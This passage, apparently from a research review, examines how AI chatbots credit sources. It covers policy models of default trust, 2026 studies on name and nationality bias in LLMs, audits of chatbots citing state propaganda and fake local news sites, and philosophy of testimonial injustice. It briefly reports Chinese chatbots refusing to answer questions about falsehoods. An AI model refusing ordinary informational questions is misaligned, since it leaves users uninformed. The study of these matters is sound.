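- 300 come from honest but little-known sources and are 85% true. It has such evidence for 100 of them.
- 100 come from fake news sites and are 20% true. For 10 of them, it has misleading evidence that the site is reliable.

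We assume that monitoring catches half of the fake sites' false claims and nothing else, and that the claims backed by evidence are as accurate as the rest of their group.

| Policy | True claims believed | False claims believed | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default trust with monitoring | 845 | 115 | Most of what the AI finds is true, even after publishers learn the policy, and the AI notices signs of unreliability |
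| Positive reasons for every source | 467 | 43 | Evidence about most individual sources exists, the AI can judge it, and users can afford to lose the rest |
| A default for each class of source | 657 | 53 | Classes differ in accuracy, the AI can tell them apart, and sources can't easily fake their class |

The best choice depends on how much harm a false belief does compared with the good a true one does. In this example, default trust is best if the harm is less than about three times the good, class defaults are best from there up to 19 times, and demanding positive reasons is best above that. If the fake sites triple their output, class defaults become better than default trust once the harm exceeds about 1.8 times the good. If half of the original 100 fake claims pass as the work of recognised institutions, that threshold rises to about seven times.

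The case for default trust looks weakest given the evidence on how well models monitor their sources for unreliability. The models Guo and colleagues tested gave weight to sources that the prompt had declared worthless, and no model in *The SMeL Test* consistently picked the right source when two conflicted. Newer and larger systems may do better, but a developer would have to show this before relying on it.

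Requiring an AI to give reasons for trusting each source doesn't necessarily help. In a preliminary experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. The model's score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. This was one small trial, but it suggests that telling a model to judge sources helps little unless it also has good evidence to judge them by.

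The best starting point is a default level of trust for each class of source, provided that evidence about an individual source can override it. *Whose Facts Win?* distinguishes presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report about a source. An AI can start with the first and revise it using the second. It should define its classes by subject as well as by publisher, because a clerk's minutes are excellent evidence of how a candidate voted but poor evidence of whether the flood defences would have worked.

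For the county question, the AI would accept the minutes without investigating the clerk. It would not accept the article on its own, because an unfamiliar site writing about a candidate before an election is the kind of source that fake sites imitate. If the minutes weren't available, it could look for evidence that the site had sent a reporter to the meeting, or for an account by someone else who was there.

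## How current AI systems credit sources

Giving each class of source its own default level of trust works only if an AI can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and answers accordingly. Researchers have tested both by changing a source's name or track record and keeping everything else the same. Journalists and companies have also audited the chatbots people use, which search the web and choose what to cite.

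### The same text under another name

In *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), Loi tested whether a name alone changes a model's rating of an argument's strength. The study used three pairs of opposing texts, one pair each on American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on government debt and Swiss nuclear energy. Loi registered the plan publicly and collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator called Jev. Each rating came from a separate request, so the models couldn't compare one name with another.

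OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.359 out of 1 when the text carried the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it carried the name of the College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.742 under CODEPINK and 0.721 under the College Republicans. Changing the name therefore moved the score by 0.28 on the national-security argument and hardly at all on the civil-rights one. A general penalty for CODEPINK should have lowered both scores by about the same amount, and a weaker national-security text should have scored lower under both names, so even together these two explanations can't account for the difference.

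Loi thinks a likely reason is that models respond to how well an argument matches the views they associate with its source. The study can't confirm this, because Sol might also have treated College Republicans as more knowledgeable about national security. It also can't show whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it, because no model rated the texts without a name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed similar effects on some German and Swiss texts, while GPT-4o and Jev showed only small ones.

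The models were rating the strength of an argument, which a reader can largely inspect, so the name attached to it should matter little. When a claim does rest on the source's word, a surprising position can make it more credible, as when a campaign admits an unpopular vote. In an earlier set of 26 exploratory runs, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent in how it rated two politicians who both appeared to argue against their usual views. The rating of an argument for reforming the German debt limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness. The rating of an argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, and the model's stated reason was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual support for public spending. The model saw several names in the same conversation,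 so its earlier ratings may have influenced later ones. Loi uses the inconsistency to argue that AI systems need explicit rules about sources.

People and AI models both judge a statement partly by who makes it, but they don't always favour the same speakers. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, reused an experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated obscure, meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People gave the scientist an average of 4.34 out of 7 for credibility and the guru 3.69. Guan put the same statements to six models. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of 301 of the original participants. The guru scored higher in ten of the twelve sets of answers, and the other two were practically ties.

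Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The scientist scored higher in ten of the twelve combinations, mainly because the guru's ratings fell. The models seem to have favored whoever usually talks in that style, which is a poor guide when the statements are meaningless. But Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other statements might give different results. People can also be more suggestible than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues bias people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models.

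### Choosing among search results

When an AI searches the web, the names attached to the results can decide which one it chooses. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* For each of 3,855 news events, models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

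Some of the source preferences Khan and colleagues found in models were reasonable. When the researchers attached journals' names to research papers, the New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons for papers about health, but only 19% for papers about computer vision. Other preferences are hard to defend. Some models favoured news accounts with more followers, and others favoured accounts with fewer. Models also often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since.

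Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how often such preferences lead a model to choose a worse result. They had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. They then compared pairs of results in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so only 2% of the time. When the model had no clear preference between the two sites, it chose the worse item 19% of the time. These percentages cover only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two items.

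Song and colleagues tested whether the site names themselves mattered by relabelling items without changing their titles or content. Every model selected the same content more often under a preferred site's name. Choosing a hotel differs somewhat from believing a news story, but the user still relies on the site for accurate details, such as whether the room has a balcony.

The researchers offer a more charitable explanation, that when a listing leaves out a detail the user wants, the model may fill the gap with its general impression of the site. Adding the missing details did weaken the preference. A hearer with a default for each class of source would do something similar, relying on the source's reputation only where better evidence is missing. But the models often chose the item from the site they preferred even when only the other item was known to meet a requirement, which goes well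 beyond filling gaps. Training can also create such a preference. When Song and colleagues trained a model on examples in which one site usually had the better item, the model learned to prefer that site.

### Whether reliable sources get more weight

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a test of whether models trust reliable news sites more than unreliable ones. The researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then tell it the figure a named news site gives, which is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and ask the question again. A model that weighs its sources well should change its answer more when the site is reliable.

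The team ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, using 132 news sites whose reliability other researchers had scored by combining several existing ratings. The models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. When the question and the multiplier were the same, they made the larger change for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, although both effects were tiny.

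This failure could occur because a model cannot identify reliable sites, or because it can but does not use that information. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability before answering. The ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' scores, at 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The size of the change in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the researchers' scores. So the models rated many sites inaccurately and made only partial use of their own ratings.

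Even the correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much the models used what they knew about the site. They saw the claim when they rated the site, so absurd claims could have produced a correlation by making a model both rate the site lower and refuse to change its answer, regardless of what it knew about the site.

Larger and newer models were better at resisting false claims but no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5, the newest tested, kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was no better than average at giving reliable sites more weight. It seems to have relied on its existing knowledge of the subject to judge claims, which is sensible when that knowledge is good. An AI asked about a vote in a small county usually lacks such knowledge, so it needs to judge the source.

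The test is limited to numerical questions, and it tells a model what a site reported, which is simpler than having the model search for the page. Two of the models did no better, though, when the researchers presented the claim as a search result. The researchers also assigned true and false figures to the sites without regard to reliability, so ignoring the source did not make a model's answers less accurate in the test. But the models had no information about how the figures were assigned, and on the real web ignoring the source would reduce their accuracy.

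These weak effects are compatible with the strong brand preferences that Khan and Song found. When two items are nearly equal, a slight preference for one name is enough to decide between them. In Learn2Discern, the model already had an answer and had to choose how far to revise it, so a slight preference for reliable sources would change the answer only slightly.

### How far a good record carries

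Models do better when they are shown evidence about a source. In another of Guan's experiments, two people in an invented village forecast whether the river would rise, and a log shows that one was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each then endorses explanations of events in the village, and the model rates each explanation's likelihood from 0 to 100. An explanation might attribute a recurring fever to conditions in the goat pens, a hidden natural cause, or to spirits of the burial ground.

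The table shows how many points more the models gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

| Model | New river forecast | Hidden natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
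| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

If the river is equally likely beforehand to rise or fall, Bayes' rule implies that the hearer should give the better forecaster's prediction a credence of about 0.9 and the other's about 0.5. This gap of 40 points is a rough standard, and a cautious hearer would aim for a slightly smaller one because twenty weeks is a short record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen came close to 40 points, while GPT-5 and Llama used less than half of the evidence.

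Five of the models also treated the forecaster's record as a reason to believe the forecaster about hidden natural causes, and DeepSeek gave it as much weight there as on questions about the river. This looks too generous, because good forecasts suggest that someone is careful and perhaps honest but show little about whether that person understands fevers. Fricker would want evidence of competence on the particular subject. However, Guan doesn't count the answers as mistakes, because nothing in the invented village settles what caused the fever.

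The models may have ignored the record on spiritual causes because they treated it as irrelevant, or because they rated spirits so unlikely that no endorsement could make much difference. To test this, Guan prompted them to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people take spirits to exist. They then gave unendorsed spiritual claims between 26 and 63 points, which left plenty of room for an endorsement to matter. The two Claude models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still gave the record much less weight on spiritual causes than on natural ones. The difference disappeared for Qwen, and Llama gave the record little weight on either kind of cause. These results are less certain than the main ones because they come from one response per prompt.

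The models' judgments also depended on how a source claimed to know things. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, every model gave the forecaster's record less weight on questions about natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points. An appeal to intuition had at least as large an effect on Claude Haiku and Qwen, so their results may reflect the lack of a checkable method rather than the mention of a spirit.

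The models in Guan's experiment had a clear log of successes and failures, whereas those in Learn2Discern had to remember what kind of site they were dealing with. An AI might therefore weigh its sources better if search results included each publisher's record of accuracy, though neither experiment tested this.

### Chatbots and state propaganda

Experiments like these leave out much of what a chatbot does, such as deciding what to search for and which pages to open, but audits of the finished products include it. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard researchers asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions in mid-July 2026 about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, one question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind asked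 why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

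Chatbots checked their sources more carefully in some answers than in others. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

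NPR also noticed that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers where it failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been fewer good sources on those questions, which would make Claude both more likely to cite state-aligned ones and less likely to find the truth.

### Chatbots and fake local news

Chatbots did much worse at recognising partisan sites that look like local newspapers. NewsGuard audited seven chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often,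 in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the difference between those two is ten answers.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more during the period, so even a chatbot that treated both sides equally would cite them more often. The gap could still reflect a political preference like the one Khan and colleagues found.

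NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells reliability ratings for news sources. In May 2026 it announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would display the ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension gives users some of the information about sources that the chatbots left out, so an audit showing that omission also advertises the product. This is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the count wrong. NewsGuard also took part in the propaganda test, which was fairly favourable to the chatbots.

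A month later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported NPR's test of ChatGPT, which involved a network of sites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive congressional races, or about half of those NPR collected.

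In one answer, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first among Michigan candidates who care about affordability, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 articles it had published were about McCann. Huo couldn't find out who ran the site, and McCann was among the candidates who denied involvement or didn't reply.

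The Beacon is very like the unknown site in the county example. A look at its other articles would have shown that this supposed local paper covered only one person, which is a defeater for at least its claim to be a newspaper. The article may still have described McCann's plans accurately, since people promoting a candidate usually know what the candidate has promised. But ChatGPT's answer implied that McCann's plan was more detailed than everyone else's, and a candidate's promoters are a poor source for that comparison.

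Credible-sounding names probably help these sites. Khan and colleagues found that a model could fail to connect an organisation with an account whose name looked different. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the organisation's X handle. The researchers warn that relying on how a name looks could also help impostors. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots in an earlier NewsGuard audit sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations.

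### Why the audits disagree

A chatbot may be behaving consistently even if one audit finds that it debunks most propaganda and another finds that it cites fake newspapers in half its election answers, because the two audits addressed different questions and counted different things.

The choice of questions strongly affects audit results. NewsGuard's regular audits include leading questions and requests written as if by someone trying to spread a falsehood. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as a test of the conditions where the stakes are highest. In 2024, the broadcaster VOA reported that about 70% of the falsehoods chatbots repeated in one set of tests came in response to such requests. The same chatbot would therefore do better in an audit made up of ordinary questions. Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were rare and unrepresentative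 of normal use. That is a fair objection to treating the results as an average error rate, but rare questions are often the ones propagandists care about.

Auditors also disagree about what counts as failure. The company Forum AI collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots, and its *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a material flaw in an answer about the midterms at 90%. A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation of foreign state media. Factual errors appeared in nearly 36% of the election answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, but most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots refusing to answer.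 A refusal leaves the user uninformed, but it doesn't show that the chatbot believed the falsehood.

The most important factor for an AI intermediary is how much reliable information it can find. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time when there is good coverage and 50% of the time when there is not. An accurate audit would find it right about 91% of the time if 90% of the questions had good coverage, but only 59% of the time if 20% did.

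Journalists and fact-checkers usually examine state propaganda about a war, but a county candidate's vote may interest only the candidate's supporters and opponents. Web search can therefore help a chatbot answer questions about the war and hurt its answers about the vote. A chatbot without search might admit that it doesn't know how the candidate voted, while one with search might find a fake newspaper's report of the vote.

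Good information doesn't help if the AI doesn't find or believe it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. The election group States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six American states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI in 55.6%.

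Audit results also go out of date, partly because companies respond to the audits and partly because chatbots improve. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. That protects users who ask the same questions, but it gives little indication of how Bing would handle a new falsehood. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

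### Which policy the systems resemble

None of the chatbots behaves as if it needed positive reasons to trust each source. ChatGPT could not have found much evidence that the Kalamazoo Beacon was reliable, because the site had published only 16 articles and nobody could say who ran it. A chatbot that required such evidence would have left the site out or described it as unverified.

The experiments offer some support for the idea that models have a different default level of trust for each class of source. They favour medical journals on health and scientists on physics, and some rely on a site's reputation when a listing lacks details. But how they class a source depends heavily on how familiar its name is and whether it sounds right for the subject. Learn2Discern found that models gave reliable news sites hardly any extra weight, and a fake local paper with a well-chosen name can be classed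 with trusted sources.

Chatbots that search the web come closest to default trust with monitoring, though the monitoring is uneven. They detect many falsehoods that journalists have already exposed, and occasionally question where a number came from. They seldom tell the user that an unfamiliar site is partisan, even when its other articles make this obvious. The audits can't show whether the chatbot missed the problem or detected it without telling the user, and they don't count sites that a chatbot rejected before answering. Some of the monitoring may happen in the search engine. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the network that ChatGPT cited, although Gemini cited other partisan lookalikes in 41.7% of its answers to NewsGuard.

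The best policy depends considerably on how good the monitoring is. In the invented example of 1,000 claims, monitoring caught half of the fake sites' false claims. If it caught none, default trust would lead the AI to believe 155 false claims instead of 115. Class defaults would then be better once the harm from a false belief reached about 1.8 times the benefit of a true one, instead of about three times.

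## When a source gets too little or too much credit

An AI that judges publishers by how familiar their names are will trust some sources more than their records justify, and others less. Its users then miss true claims and accept false ones. Philosophers have been at least as interested in how getting too much or too little credit affects the speaker.

In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering the man she was going to marry. The man's father tells her, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." The scene opens Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007). (Miranda Fricker is not the Elizabeth Fricker who defends local reductionism.)

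### Testimonial injustice

A speaker has a credibility deficit when a hearer gives her less belief than the evidence supports, and a credibility excess when the hearer gives her more. Miranda Fricker calls a deficit a testimonial injustice if the hearer's prejudice causes it. In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race or sex. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. The white jurors can't bring themselves to believe Tom Robinson, a black man accused of rape, and they convict him even though the evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled.

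Giving a source too little credit because of an honest mistake is not an injustice. Suppose an ethicist looks up a fellow academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on ethics, when he is actually a medical ethicist. Miranda Fricker considers this bad luck, and even if the search had been hopelessly careless, she would call it a stupid mistake and not an injustice.

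An AI could easily make the same mistake about a source and repeat it in thousands of conversations. But if the AI has no prejudices, its mistake is not an injustice under this definition. Elizabeth Anderson has argued that social structures can cause epistemic injustice without any prejudice in the exchange itself, and Jennifer Lackey finds the argument convincing. Anderson's wider account suits AI better, since an honest source loses the same readers whatever the reason for the mistake.

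### Matching credit to the evidence

Miranda Fricker thinks it is obvious that hearers should match the credit they give a speaker to the evidence that what the speaker says is true. Lackey (2017), in *Norms of Credibility*, calls this the Evidentialist Norm and rejects three rivals to it, but does not endorse the norm itself.

Ishani Maitra proposed that hearers owe the credit a speaker deserves only to people with whom they have a special relationship, as jurors do with a defendant. In her example, a reader, Zara, deletes an article because its author supports the Tea Party, and Maitra thinks Zara does not wrong him. Lackey replies that someone who dismisses a stranger's views because the stranger is black clearly wrongs him, though they have no relationship. The proposal would also leave an AI with almost no duties to its sources, because it has no relationship with most of them.

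A second proposal limits the duty to cases where the speaker has a lot at stake. Lackey objects that hearers often can't know whether the speaker does. A birdwatcher might be devastated if people doubted that he saw a hawk, and nobody could be expected to guess that he would be.

The third rival, Karen Jones's Independence Rule, applies to astonishing reports. Under this rule, the hearer judges the witness and the story separately, then combines the two judgments. Otherwise distrust of the witness may count twice, once directly and once by making the story seem less likely. Lackey imagines a woman on a Chicago train who says she saw a jaguar in her backyard. If the hearer sets the story aside, he can judge the woman only by her appearance and manner, and prejudice can easily influence that judgment.

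The Bayesian model of unreliable sources supports part of each view. It keeps the prior separate from the likelihood ratio, so distrust counts only once, as Jones wants. But an unlikely report also makes the hearer trust its source less, which Jones's rule forbids.

### How excess credit does harm

Miranda Fricker doesn't think a single case of excess credit is an injustice, because it doesn't insult or undermine the speaker as someone with knowledge, even when it puts the speaker at a disadvantage. She makes an exception for a lifetime of excess credit, which might leave a member of a ruling elite too arrogant to learn from anyone. She also denies that credibility is a scarce good, like money, that one person gets at another's expense.

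Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, disagrees on both points. She describes male scientists who judge their female colleagues' reliability correctly, and so give them the credit they are due. The men still never believe the women, because they always consider themselves more reliable, without evidence.

An AI can judge one source's reliability correctly and still disbelieve it because it gives a conflicting source too much credit. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that a candidate voted for or against a bond. A resident who attended the meeting says the candidate voted against it, and a newspaper reports that the candidate voted for it. If each report deserves a likelihood ratio of 4, they cancel out, and the AI's credence that the candidate voted against the bond should stay at 0.5. If the AI correctly gives the resident's report a 4 but gives the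 newspaper's a 16, that credence falls to 0.2.

*Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* uses a Bayesian analysis to argue that whether credibility is scarce, and whether giving a source too much of it is generally a wrong, depends on which of two concepts of credibility is meant. The calculation suggests one such distinction, between ratios and probabilities. The AI could give both sources a ratio of 16, so ratios aren't scarce. But the probabilities that the resident is right and that the newspaper is right must add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls.

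Lackey's most serious example is Audrey Edmunds, who looked after children and went on trial in 1996 over a baby's death. Medical experts testified that three symptoms could only have come from shaking. On that evidence alone, the court convicted her of reckless homicide and sentenced her to eighteen years. From 2001, research showed that infections and other illnesses could cause the same symptoms. Lackey's stronger point is that the experts' word cancelled out everything else, so no amount of evidence for the defence could have mattered. That point holds even if the jurors had good reason to trust the doctors in 1996.

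She replaces the Evidentialist Norm with the Wide Norm, which requires hearers to match the credit they give everyone relevant to the conversation, including themselves, to the evidence they have and the evidence they should have. An AI that followed this norm would give an answer it remembers from training no special privilege over a source that contradicts it. It also couldn't excuse misjudging a website by saying it hadn't looked at the site's other articles, if they were one click away.

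Some speakers never have their reliability judged. Lackey imagines male scientists who form no opinion of their female colleagues' reliability because they never intend to rely on them. A search tool that opens only the top few results treats every other site the same way. It can't assess the whole web, and Lackey accepts that a surgeon in the middle of an operation needn't assess what the nurses say about the weather. But if the ranking always favours the same publishers, the others will never have a chance to prove reliable.

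### What the basic rules do to small sources

The earlier invented example, which compared three policies on 1,000 claims, also shows who gains and loses under each. The table gives the share of each group's claims that the AI would believe.

| Policy | Recognised institutions (95% true) | Honest little-known sources (85% true) | Fake news sites (20% true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default trust with monitoring | 100% | 100% | 60% |
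| Positive reasons for every source | 67% | 33% | 10% |
| A default for each class of source | 100% | 33% | 10% |

Requiring positive reasons to trust a source hurts little-known sources most, because they are less likely to have published records or institutions to vouch for them. Trusting sources by default avoids this harm, but it also lets through most of what impostors publish. Class defaults, which looked like the best starting point for accuracy, widen the gap between institutions and honest small sources because they relax the standard only for institutions.

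*Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models contradictory facts about invented people and organisations, attributed to invented sources. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's sex or age had only a weak effect, with most models favouring women and older people.

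A preference for institutions can be reasonable, because a civil registry is better evidence of someone's date of birth than an anonymous account is. A preference for popularity is harder to justify. Simulations in *Credibility Excess as an Epistemic Injustice* suggest that when members of a dominant group give one another too much credit, they can gain a knowledge advantage over outsiders. Large publishers that cite one another might benefit in a similar way.

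### Whether group statistics may set an individual's credit

Miranda Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to judge credibility quickly, and that using one can be entirely proper. On her account, a stereotype is prejudiced when it doesn't respond properly to evidence. A group's average can therefore be a reasonable starting point.

The average accuracy of a source's group should matter less as evidence about the individual source comes in. Suppose large newspapers are 90% accurate and small ones 80%, and an AI gives each average the weight of ten past reports. It then checks twenty reports from one newspaper of each size and finds nineteen correct in each case. Its estimates become 93% for the large newspaper and 90% for the small one, so the gap shrinks from ten points to about three.

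The problem arises when the AI has no individual evidence about a claim. In the invented example, this is true of 200 of the claims from honest little-known sources and about 90 of those from fake sites. If the AI can't tell these apart, it should expect about 65% of them to be true. The honest sources are right 85% of the time, but their claims get less credit because the AI can't distinguish them from the fake sites' claims. This isn't a deficit as Miranda Fricker defines it, because 65% is what the AI's evidence supports. It could still be a deficit under Lackey's norm if a quick look at each site would have shown which were honest.

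It also matters which group the AI uses to judge a source. Whether a publisher names its staff is some evidence of whether it checks its stories, but a speaker's nationality usually has no bearing on accuracy. Even if reports from one country were less accurate because few people there could see official records, the relevant fact would be whether the speaker had access to them, and the AI could ask about that directly.

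### "A person from China"

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether stating an author's nationality changes how much models agree with a text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) together wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no named source, attribution to "a person" and attribution to "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings.

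When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics. On international politics, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 5 for the other two models. DeepSeek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

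Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but they don't attribute it to xenophobia. They think the models expect people to share their government's position and give lower ratings to statements that don't fit. Loi, whose experiments with political sources had broadly similar results, argues that this narrower explanation fits the clearest examples better than the label "anti-Chinese bias" does. In the Taiwan case, DeepSeek's written explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle.

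Other results favour the narrower explanation too. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. There was no visible anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics. DeepSeek may also have learned to follow the Chinese government's line, which could explain why its agreement with another pro-independence statement fell from 50% to 0% when it was told that it had written the statement.

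Even if the models were judging how well each statement fit its speaker, they were treating the speakers unfairly. Munroe (2016), in *Testimonial injustice and prescriptive credibility deficits*, argues that people can lose credibility because they don't act as others expect their group to. A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwan's independence can lose credibility this way. If anything, taking a position that could harm the speaker is a reason to think the speaker sincere. A poor fit might justify doubting that a Chinese person wrote the statement, but it isn't evidence about whether the statement is right.

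The models rated opinions rather than reports of fact, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an AI would treat a Chinese eyewitness. All four models are also well over a year old.

### Bias as misplaced entitlement

Burge held that hearers may be entitled to trust without having evidence for it. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, use a related idea from the philosopher Crispin Wright to define social bias. Wright argued that people may accept certain basic assumptions without evidence, because any attempt to prove them would already rely on them. "People are generally trustworthy" is one such assumption. Mothilal and colleagues contrast it with "only people from group A are generally trustworthy". A prejudiced person may treat the second claim as equally basic. They call this a misplaced entitlement, because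 nobody needs the claim to reason about people and ordinary evidence can refute it.

The definition identifies one way default trust can go wrong. An AI that believed local residents by default but asked immigrants for proof would be limiting default trust to one group without justification. The definition works less well for comparative claims, such as the claim that one group is somewhat more accurate than another. These claims may be true or false, and people seldom treat them as basic. An AI's trust in county clerks rests on a claim of this kind, so it needs evidence.

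The researchers then gave eight models 2,457 prejudiced texts and asked who would find each one acceptable. The models had to describe that person by characteristics such as sex and nationality, or answer "Unknown". Since the prompt gave no information about any person, the researchers counted every other answer as bias. GPT-5.1 with reasoning named an average of 5.33 characteristics per text, while OLMo 3.1 with reasoning named 0.02. In 44% of responses about anti-Muslim texts, models named Muslims as people who would accept them. Reminding the models that they could answer "Unknown" lowered most scores, but not to zero.

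Mothilal and colleagues say that a model generalises too hastily if it reads "women are too emotional to lead" and infers that a man would agree, even if men hold this view more often. They are right if the model states this as a fact about a particular person. But if men do hold the view more often, it would be reasonable for the model to raise the probability that someone who holds it is a man, and the test can't distinguish this from prejudice. The test also measures the model's assumptions about who holds an opinion, not how much it would believe anyone.

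### What a fair rule would include

These arguments suggest several requirements for an AI that weighs sources:

1. Set the starting credit for each kind of source by its accuracy on the subject, not by its fame.
2. Look for evidence about the individual source before marking it down for its class, if that evidence is easy to find.
3. Hold every party to a disagreement to the same standard, including the AI's own remembered answer.
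4. Give no weight to a speaker's nationality, race or sex in itself. If it seems relevant to what the speaker could know, ask about that instead.
5. Treat a claim from a source with no record as unconfirmed, not as false.

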